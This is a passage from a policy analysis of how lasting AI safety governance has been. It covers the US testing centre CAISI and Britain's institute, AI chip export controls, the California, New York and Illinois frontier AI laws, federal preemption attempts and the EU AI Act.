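The table contains two sets of legal duties on companies, one of which lasted less than fifteen months and the other eighteen days. The second ended without any change of government. The previous section's calculation counted only changes of party, so it understates the risk to a policy that one person can alter. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) called the month to mid-June "a blur of zigs and zags", which would have given a company little basis for deciding how much to invest in compliance.

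### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute two days after Biden signed his order, and placed it inside NIST. The order required NIST to write testing guidelines but did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not close the institute. In August 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their new models before and after release.

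The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and in June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its new mandate dropped the word "safety" and added assessing foreign models, especially Chinese ones, but testing models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical capabilities remained central to its work. Trump had campaigned against Biden's AI policy, yet the testing programme his officials now rely on began under Biden, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) points out. On May 5, 2026, the centre extended the programme through new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Knowledge Hub Media, 2026), which raised the number of companies with agreements from two to five.

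The centre's funding did not grow at the same rate. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026), a letter from members of the House, gives the centre's share of NIST's $1.85 billion appropriation for the previous year as $10 million. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's total for fiscal 2026 at about $15 million, including part of a federal technology loan. It estimates that even a limited version of the centre, able to run basic evaluations and write baseline standards, would need $26 million a year.

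Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman who has sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thinks it needs close to $100 million, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, agreed at a January 2026 hearing that it "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

The leadership has been less stable than the budget. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, then dropped him during the hiring process. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) names his replacement as Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall resigned after three months, as Stanciuc reported in July in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026).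 NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head alongside his main job, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026).

In June a Republican senator asked the White House about reports that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its test results (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). In November ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described the centre as a "tiny" division with no permanent leader, no published research and staff who reported to the White House.

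The centre shows some signs of being hollowed out, but the case is not clear-cut. A president who wanted it to fade away would probably not have its staff report to the White House, and it may now have more influence over model releases than it had when it published papers. But people outside the government can no longer tell what it tested, what it found, or whether anyone overruled it.

No statute requires the testing centre to exist, so a commerce secretary could close it by memo. An appropriation funds it for a year, and the 2020 law that called for the risk framework supports NIST's wider AI work without requiring a testing centre.

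### The British institute

Britain's institute has faced less disruption than its American counterpart. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, building on a taskforce it had given £100 million. Labour won the July 2024 election and kept the institute. In February 2025 the Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, stopped its work on bias and freedom of speech, and added a team on criminal misuse. Ian Hogarth, the chairman the Conservatives had appointed, stayed on. The institute kept testing frontier models and publishing research, with a budget of about £66 million a year, several times what the American institute received.

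This was a mild test, though, because Labour had campaigned on binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models and was if anything keener on regulation than the outgoing government. The institute began as part of a government department, with no act of Parliament behind it, so a minister who disliked it could have closed it as easily as an American one could have closed CAISI. British ministers have closed agencies that earlier ministers set up, which suggests that this is a real possibility after a less friendly election. Britain's experience does show that an institute can change its name and drop some topics without losing its main function, so the American renaming does not by itself prove decline.

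### Wasted effort or useful capacity

Biden's executive action was arguably largely wasted because only one party supported it. Its only binding requirement for developers ended on the first day of the next administration, and the later orders did not restore it. Republican senator Ted Cruz had attacked the draft order as creating "barriers to innovation disguised as safety measures", and his party's platform then promised to repeal the order.

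Republican voters were less hostile, and 64% of them supported the order in an AI Policy Institute poll taken around the time of the signing. But it also covered civil rights, workers and consumer protection, which made it easier for Republican politicians to reject as a package. A narrow order on reporting might have attracted less attention, which Freitas-Groff found to be one of the few things that shorten a policy's life. Trump might equally have cancelled it along with the other 77 documents he cancelled that day.

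The case for the opposite view is that when Trump's officials became worried about Mythos, they already had a testing centre with staff, working agreements and some experience of frontier models. CAISI took part in the June talks with Anthropic, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects its expertise to play a meaningful role in reviews under the new order. If Biden had left nothing behind, the administration would have had to assemble that expertise during a dispute.

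But the Biden-era inheritance deserves only limited credit. Order 14409 gives the leading roles to the Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency, and lists NIST only among those to be consulted. The NSA could presumably have measured hacking ability without a Biden-era institute. A frightening model changed the administration's mind, and the administration would probably have found someone to test it. CAISI's experience is harder to replace for biological and chemical risks, but the new framework's threshold doesn't cover them.

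Building capacity still seems to have been the better choice. The institute survived partly because companies joined voluntarily, it cost almost nothing by federal standards, and a new government could redirect its staff's existing skills to Chinese models and cyberattacks. That flexibility also limits its value to a safety plan, especially one that relies on such institutes to judge when a model has become too dangerous. CAISI has no legal power to stop a release, and if it judged a model too dangerous today, the White House could decide whether anyone else heard about it.

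## Export controls on AI chips

Advocates often describe compute governance as the AI safety strategy that both American parties support, and it has outlasted Biden's executive order. Trump cut the Chinese company Huawei off from American chip technology in 2019 and 2020. Biden extended the controls to all Chinese buyers of advanced AI chips in 2022, and Trump kept controls of this kind when he returned in 2025. The effort to keep the best AI chips out of China has therefore survived two changes of party in the White House, but the definition of "best" has been much less stable. The rules changed five times in 2025, and Trump made four of those changes.

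### How the controls work

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security keeps a list of goods that need an export licence. Whether an AI chip is on the list depends mainly on its total processing performance, which is the number of operations it performs each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for training AI models in 2022, performs 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its total is 312 × 16 = 4,992, above the main threshold of 4,800. Officials also look at performance density, which is the total divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, so that buyers cannot get around the threshold by using many small but advanced chips.

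An exporter whose chip exceeds a threshold must apply for a licence. For China, the bureau long applied a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse unless there was a special reason to approve. It can switch to case-by-case review, which may open the Chinese market without changing the thresholds.

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them. American law applies to them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers goods made abroad with American technology or in plants that depend on American equipment, as nearly every advanced chip plant does. Since 2023 the rules have also depended on where the buyer has its headquarters, so a company based in Beijing needs a licence for chips going to its data centre in Malaysia. The rules have not stopped the same company from renting time on chips that someone else owns there.

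This reach depends on the concentrated supply chain that Barnett and Scher described. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory they need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines that print the finest circuits. Because of the same concentration, a single rule costs one firm, Nvidia, billions of dollars, and Nvidia can afford to fight it.

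### From the A100 to the H200

The rules of October 7, 2022 covered chips that scored 4,800 or more and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the processing performance of an A100 but transferred data at only 400 gigabytes a second. On October 17, 2023 the Biden administration dropped the transfer-rate test and added the density measure, with lower thresholds for denser chips. Nvidia then designed the H20. It scored 2,368, just below a threshold of 2,400, but had fast memory that made it good at running finished models.

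The AI Diffusion Rule, published a week before Biden left office in January 2025, was the closest the United States has come to governing the worldwide distribution of AI computing. It let the United States and 18 close allies buy chips almost freely and kept the ban on sales to China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes. The remaining countries, which make up most of the world, each got a quota equivalent to roughly 50,000 top chips through 2027, with ways for trusted companies to buy more. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it.

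By then the department had also tightened the controls. In April 2025 it told Nvidia by letter that the H20 chip needed a licence for China, which cost the company about $4.5 billion in unsold stock and commitments. In July the department said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue from those sales.

Trump announced in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell China the much stronger H200, which scores 15,832, more than three times the original threshold. The government's share of those sales is 25%, according to Chief Investment Officer's *US House Passes $900B Defense Bill, Tightening Controls on Investments Into China*. On the day of Trump's announcement, the Justice Department said it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million of H100 and H200 chips. A January 2026 regulation replaced the presumption of denial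 with case-by-case review for chips that score below 21,000 and have a memory speed below a set limit.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 bars the government from charging for export licences, and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. To get around both bans, the administration decided to route the chips through the United States for testing and collect the 25% as an import tariff.

At the end of 2026 the January rule is still in place, but the trade under it has become a scandal. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the administration approved huge sales to Chinese companies, that federal investigators are looking into whether chips were illegally rerouted, and that the Commerce Department has restricted seven Asian firms. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia has stopped selling licensed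 H200s but still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China last quarter.

### Elections, lobbying and trade

Of the large reversals since 2022, only the end of the Diffusion Rule appears to have resulted from an election. Joe Biden issued the rule just before leaving office, and his successor from the other party, Donald Trump, cancelled it within four months. There were other causes too. Nvidia had campaigned against the rule, and the Commerce Department dropped it on the day Trump arrived in Saudi Arabia, where he was promoting sales of American AI chips to the Gulf states.

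Trade bargaining explains more of the H20 decisions. The administration blocked H20 sales to China in April 2025, at the height of a tariff war in which China had restricted its exports of rare-earth magnets. When the administration reversed the block in July, Commerce Secretary Lutnick said the chip sales were part of a deal over the magnets. But Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had met Trump days earlier, and nobody outside the White House can say whether the meeting or the magnet deal mattered more.

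Lobbying is the better explanation for the H200 decision. Chinese regulators had spent the second half of 2025 discouraging companies from buying the H20, so permission to buy a better American chip was an odd concession to offer. The administration argued that Chinese developers should depend on American technology, as Nvidia had for years. Officials may sincerely have come to agree with the company, but a policy that one persuasive executive can change is not very durable.

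Nvidia's influence is easiest to see in Congress. In October 2025 the Senate voted 77 to 20 for an annual defence bill that included the GAIN AI Act, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones. Its text in the Congressional Record (2025) also declared a policy of denying export licences for any chip scoring 4,800 or above, which would have ruled out the H200. Negotiators removed the act from the bill in December after reported resistance from the White House, according to The Hill (2025). Its sponsor, Republican senator Jim Banks, later told Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight it.

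The legal basis for the controls stayed the same throughout. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act as part of the 2018 defence bill, by 359 to 54 in the House and 87 to 10 in the Senate. For most of the previous 25 years the main export-control statute had been expired, and presidents had kept the controls going by declaring a national emergency each year. The 2018 act ended that arrangement and gave the Commerce Department broad power to control exports. It sets no performance threshold for AI chips, so the same law let Biden ban H200 exports and Trump later allow them. That flexibility is probably one reason neither party has tried to repeal it.

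### Congress tries to fix the thresholds

The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), introduced in April with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, would write numerical thresholds for chips into the statute and divide the chips into two groups. "Covered" chips include those that score 4,800 or more and those with fast memory or connections, which would include the H20. Before licensing one for China, the Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application, wait 30 days, and certify that the buyer does not and will not support China's military, directly or indirectly. "Restricted" chips score 21,000 or more, or came to market after January 1, 2026 and score at least 4,800. The department would have to refuse every application for these. Because of the release-date rule, Nvidia could not avoid the ban by designing a new chip that scores just under 21,000.

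The bill would also cancel existing licences and block new ones until 14 days after the department delivered an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" to Congress. That condition is weak because the administration decides when to finish the document. Starting 24 months after delivery, the department could also change the thresholds if it consulted Congress and got majority approval from an interagency committee, whose members work for the president.

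| Nvidia chip | Total processing performance | October 2022 rules | October 2023 rules | January 2026 rule | AI OVERWATCH Act as introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | No licence needed | No licence needed until April 2025 | Licence needed | Licence after notice to Congress |
| A100 | 4,992 | Normally refused | Normally refused | Case by case | Licence after notice to Congress |
| H200 | 15,832 | Normally refused | Normally refused | Case by case | Licence after notice to Congress |
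| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | Normally refused | Normally refused | Normally refused | Always refused |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version in January by 42 to 2, despite White House opposition, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). Under the bill, Congress could block a licence by passing a joint resolution within 30 days. FDD Action (2026), a hawkish advocacy group, compares this power to the review that Congress has had over arms sales since 1976. But Congress has never stopped an arms sale this way. A president can veto a joint resolution, as Trump did three times in 2019 over arms for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. The flat ban on restricted chips would therefore do more than the review.

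The two chambers' defence bills then diverged. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office, reported in July that the main package of Senate amendments would contain the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act (on chip tracking) and the MATCH Act (on chipmaking equipment). House members had submitted the text of the AI OVERWATCH Act and a version of the Chip Security Act to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, but neither appears among the 320 numbered floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. The House passed its bill on July 22 by 216 to 212, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The narrow vote is poor evidence of opinion on chips, since the House had also arranged to attach a contentious bill on voter eligibility.

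*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that Nvidia and its rival AMD were still lobbying against the chip provisions in September. In November Huang resigned over an affair with a suspected Chinese spy, but got his job back 11 days later. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) credits the scandal with reviving the bills, and quotes one advocate who gives at least a couple of them up to a 65% chance of passing. On December 3 the last committee chairman whose approval was needed agreed to put all three bills into the final defence bill, which Trump would find hard to veto because it also authorises military spending he wants.

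Congress had not voted on that final text by December 5. Faisal says it would ban Blackwell-class chips, Nvidia's generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. If Trump signed it this month, the guaranteed period would end in mid-2028, before the next presidential election. A statutory ban would stop Trump from lawfully trading those chips for magnets during that period, but it might not bind his successor.

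A statute does not guarantee enforcement either. In 2024 Congress voted by large majorities to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025, and Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it for about a year while he arranged a sale. A chip ban might hold up somewhat better, because an exporter who broke it under a friendly administration could still face prosecution under the next one.

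The parties have agreed on staying ahead of China. The bill's strategy is for winning an AI race, and another clause would exempt trusted American companies from licences for many data centres abroad. A safety plan that also limited American computing could not count on the same support.

### Controls built into the chips

Smuggling can undermine any of these rules. Huang acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, wants every exported chip "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to".

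One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the server. A smuggler can add delay but cannot make the signal faster, so a chip in Shanghai cannot appear to be in Singapore unless somebody extracts its key and answers from a machine near the server.

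The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law argues that such systems are untested at scale, that simpler methods relying on the chip's own report are easy to fake, and that added security mechanisms could create vulnerabilities. It compares them to the Clipper chip, an encryption device with government access that the Clinton administration promoted in the 1990s. Only one commercial phone ever used it. Such systems may also worry foreign customers. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied having built any.

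The legislation has become more cautious. The original Chip Security Act, introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on covered chips. The text submitted to the House Rules Committee in June 2026 contains tests of technical feasibility and cost and requires consultation with industry. The version now in the defence bill reportedly allows inventory monitoring as an alternative to location tracking. Nvidia has said it will require cloud companies outside the United States to run its own software, which can track processors for government audits. This requirement is contractual, so Nvidia could drop it.

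Whether hardware controls outlast a government that opposes them depends on what the hardware does. The A800's connections stayed slow whoever was president, and no inspector was needed. A location check, by contrast, only produces information. If it shows 5,000 chips in the wrong country, someone still has to investigate the seller and cut off its supply. An administration that wanted good relations with Beijing could ignore the reports without repealing any rules.

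A stricter design, which researchers at RAND call offline licensing, would make each chip stop working unless it regularly received a new authorisation code. Government inaction usually weakens controls, but under this design it would shut the chips down. A government hostile to the controls could still order that the codes be issued automatically, or let the manufacturer release an update that removed the lock. Customers would also have to accept that the US government could switch off their data centres, which might lead them to buy from Chinese suppliers instead.

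A later government can cancel an export licence, as the AI OVERWATCH Act would, but it cannot recover chips that are already running in China. A president who loosens the rules for a year therefore weakens the controls for as long as the chips sold that year keep working.

### Do controls speed up China's chipmaking?

Huang and other critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which then gets the revenue and experience it needs to catch up. If that happened, the United States would lose both the sales and its control over the supply. Beijing objects to the effect on supply chains, and in July its embassy in Washington warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

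Supporters of the controls reply that China had decided to make its own chips long before 2022. It set up a national fund for the industry in 2014, and it discouraged purchases of the H20 even after Washington allowed them, so selling it American chips does not seem to make it dependent on them. They also say that Huawei's main problem has been production rather than demand. A Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. On this view, the controls on chipmaking equipment matter most. The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands, Japan and other partners 150 days to align their rules with America's, although negotiators have replaced its ban on servicing machines in China with a requirement to get permission.

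The reply is convincing about the next few years but less so about a decade, since losing access to foreign equipment gives a country a strong reason to develop its own. The AI OVERWATCH Act itself would order officials to determine whether access to American chips would lead China to reduce its efforts to develop its own. Frequent reversals probably combine the drawbacks of both policies, because China can stock up on American chips whenever controls loosen, and its companies have another reason not to rely on those chips every time controls tighten.

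## State and European AI laws under pressure

One president could change most of the federal measures described so far. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have also passed laws on frontier AI, which no president can revoke. But an act of Congress could override all three state laws, and in 2026 the EU postponed a large part of its law.

### What California, New York and Illinois require

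In 2024 California's legislature passed a strict AI safety bill, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He signed a milder successor, SB 53, in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety legislation in the country.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, the same threshold as in Biden's order. Most of the duties fall on developers of such models whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks and respond to the results. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments. A risk counts as catastrophic if, in a single incident, the model could contribute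 to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

SB 53 does not say how good a framework must be, so a developer could comply by writing a weak one and following it. The state also cannot block a release. The threshold may become outdated as algorithms improve. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend each year whether to change the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

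New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after she and the legislature agreed on changes, which the legislature passed the following spring. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the changes cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

Illinois was the first state to require outside audits, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the engrossed text of SB 315, one stage before the final version) requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports whether the developer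 complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Large developers also pay the state's costs of running the scheme, so a later legislature would find it harder to weaken it by cutting its budget.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
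| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The two newer laws had support from both parties. SB 315 passed the Illinois House by 110 to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to Airia's *Illinois SB 315 Is a Governance Framework* (2026). AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* records a vote of 58 to 1 in the New York Senate. A change of party in either state is therefore unlikely to lead to repeal soon. The laws' sponsors won these majorities partly by asking less of companies, much as the sponsors of the Affordable Care Act gave up durable provisions to get it passed.

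### Attempts to override the states

In 2025 the Trump administration and its allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI for ten years by putting a moratorium into a budget bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024, so the moratorium would have reached far beyond frontier safety. The Senate removed the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. Supporters then hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, but House leaders dropped that plan in December, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #67*.

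Trump signed Executive Order 14365 the same month. An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because preemption has to rest on the Constitution, a treaty, a statute or an agency rule that a statute authorises. The order therefore directed federal agencies to pressure the states in other ways. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It told the Commerce Department to list states with "onerous" laws and make them ineligible for the money left over from a $42 billion broadband programme after building networks. It also told other agencies to see whether they could attach similar conditions to their own grants.

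By late November 2026 the task force had not won a court ruling against any state AI law. The main result was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act aimed to prevent discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), Colorado replaced the act in May, before any court had ruled, with a law that relies mainly on notices. The privacy group EPIC complained that this removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits probably contributed to the act's replacement, but Colorado had already postponed the act in 2025, and the governor had doubted it from the start.

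The order did not deter the states regulating frontier AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois added its audit requirement the following July. In October 2026, attorneys general from eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it marketed ChatGPT as safe while rushing its tests, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *A view from DC*. They sued under ordinary consumer protection law, which federal AI preemption might not affect.

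SB 53's chances in court are uncertain. Opponents could argue that California is regulating business in other states, but in 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California pork law that mostly affected farmers elsewhere. A free-speech challenge might do better, because SB 53 requires companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by requiring social media companies to explain how they defined hate speech and similar categories.

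The Federal Trade Commission proposed another theory in a draft policy statement in July 2026. The draft suggests that a state law like Colorado's is void where it conflicts with federal consumer protection rules, for instance by making a model distort truthful answers. A policy statement is not binding law, and the argument fits the frontier laws poorly because they do not regulate the content of models' answers.

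### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

Having three state laws protects against the failure of any one of them, but much less against Congress overriding them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each law has an independent 20% chance of being repealed by its own state over a decade. The chance of losing all three is then under 1%. If there is also a 30% chance that Congress overrides them together, the chance of losing all three rises to about 31%. Other realistic figures would give a similar result, because nearly all the risk comes from a congressional override, which would affect every state.

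In June 2026 two members of the House, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, put forward a draft of the Great American AI Act. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that the bill would have barred states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". In return, it would have required large developers to assess and disclose catastrophic risks, established CAISI in statute, and given it $100 million a year.

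Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* described the draft federal bill's audits as stronger than those in Illinois. An Illinois auditor mainly checks whether a company follows its own framework. A federal auditor, licensed by CAISI, would also have judged whether the company was doing enough to prevent a catastrophe. The draft did not require companies to follow the auditor's advice, though an aide to Trahan said the final bill would.

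Several AI safety groups opposed the draft, which would have prevented states from making their frontier AI laws stricter and might also have overridden some child safety laws. Some senior Republicans thought the preemption was too narrow. Anton Leicht, a policy analyst, argued for accepting the deal because the country needs federal expertise and institutions soon, and waiting for a better bill would take time.

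Arguments for a single standard usually start with cost. Order 14365 criticized "50 discordant State" regimes, and Levi and colleagues also describe a growing patchwork. This criticism is reasonable for state AI laws as a whole but weak for the three frontier laws, which share most of their definitions. A developer can meet the reporting deadlines of all three by reporting every serious incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

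Other arguments for a federal standard are stronger. CAISI, a federal body, can work with classified information about weapons, while a state emergency office would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. It is also fair to question whether California's legislature should set the rules for a national industry. If Congress passed strong rules and later administrations enforced them, a federal standard would probably be safer than the state laws.

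Later administrations might not enforce them. CAISI answers to the White House, and a president could neglect its licensing of auditors while the states remained barred from filling the gap. The three-year limit would have helped. If the draft had become law in mid-2026, the bar on states would have ended in mid-2029, a few months into the next presidency. But temporary preemption can become permanent. In 1998 Congress barred new state taxes on internet access for three years, then kept extending the ban, and in 2016 made it permanent.

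A safer form is "floor preemption", in which federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws stand. Trahan called for this in November in connection with a successor bill, the FRONTIER Act. The midterm elections had just given Democrats control of the House from January, so in this case a change of party strengthened the states' position. Floor preemption also leaves states a fallback if a later president stops enforcing the federal rules, but it gives companies less of the uniformity they want.

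### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, is a regulation, so it binds companies in all 27 member countries directly. Repealing it would first require a proposal from the European Commission, then the approval of a majority in the European Parliament and of at least 15 national governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population. National elections happen at different times, and each can change only one of the 27 governments. A new government that dislikes the act cannot exempt its own companies, but it can enforce the act slowly, because national authorities supervise many of the rules.

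European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, shows that the act's bans on certain uses of AI took effect on time in February 2025, as did its duties for developers of general-purpose models in August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models, which the act presumes to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. Since August 2026 the Commission can fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum is $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

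The EU delayed its rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan and AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and Parliament and the national governments adopted it within about seven months. It moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. This was the same procedure that makes repeal difficult, but it was quick once the Commission wanted a change.

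The delay came partly because the technical standards that companies were supposed to use to show compliance were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks the act demands too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they postpone the burden without reducing it.

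Ursula von der Leyen led the Commission both when it proposed the act in 2021 and when it proposed the delay, so the deferral did not follow a change of president. But the new dates fall after the French presidential election due in spring 2027, so a different French government may be in office if anyone proposes another delay. Rules that do not yet apply are easier to postpone, since few companies have paid to comply with them.

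The duties on the most powerful AI models kept their original dates despite the deferral, and the amendment added bans on some harmful uses of AI, including generating child abuse material, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*. A safety plan that relies on the act has therefore lost little so far.

### How far the rules reach

Laws in a large market can change what a company does everywhere, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. Companies do not want to give up European customers, and training a separate model for them would be very expensive. If an Illinois audit led a developer to fix its safety testing, people in Texas would benefit too, because they use the same model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three state laws together created a "de facto national compliance standard".

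This works less well for models that a company uses only internally. The EU's duties apply mainly once a company puts a model on the European market. SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Quarterly reporting can be too slow. Transformer quotes Dave Kasten as saying that Anthropic had released Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew of it, and a quarterly summary could easily have arrived after that month. California also exempts the summaries from its public records law.

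Enforcement is also thin. In September, a little over three months before the RAISE Act was due to take effect, Spangler reported that New York's new AI oversight office had its first full-time hire (*NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Voters elect the attorney general in New York, California and Illinois. In California and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so one election could suspend enforcement in either state without any repeal.

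A company can also stay out of a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its next multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Leaving California would be harder, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based there. Withdrawal also does little to protect people in the market the company left from a model that escapes control or helps someone make a pathogen.

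## Congress, the parties and AI safety

Congress can override the state laws or replace them with something stronger, and a federal statute is more likely to last if both parties want to keep it. At the end of 2026, AI safety has not become one party's cause, but it still could. Members of both parties sponsor safety bills, some of them strict, but their leaders are further apart. The Republican president has called the danger a hoax, while Democrats have promised to make AI a priority when they take over Congress in January.

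### How a new issue becomes partisan

AI policy began with unusually little party conflict. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) studied how that happened in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, and why it was starting to change. They invited 7,355 state legislators to take a survey in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied.

The parties agreed about the problem but not about how to address it. Among the legislators, 65% wanted to start regulating AI now instead of waiting, with no significant difference between the parties, and 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. However, 67% of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building up the government's own expertise in AI, which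 is the purpose of a testing institute like CAISI.

The survey had a response rate of only 2%, and only about 43 respondents were Democrats, so the percentages could easily be off by ten points or more. It also predates ChatGPT. But its results fit how legislators acted on actual bills.

Jacobson and colleagues followed four state laws through hearings and votes to find what divided the parties. They identify four triggers, including how a bill's sponsors define the problem. In 2019 an Idaho Republican sponsored a bill to require proof that the software courts use to help decide who stays in jail before trial was free of bias. Opponents denied that the software was racially biased. The sponsor dropped the requirement and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

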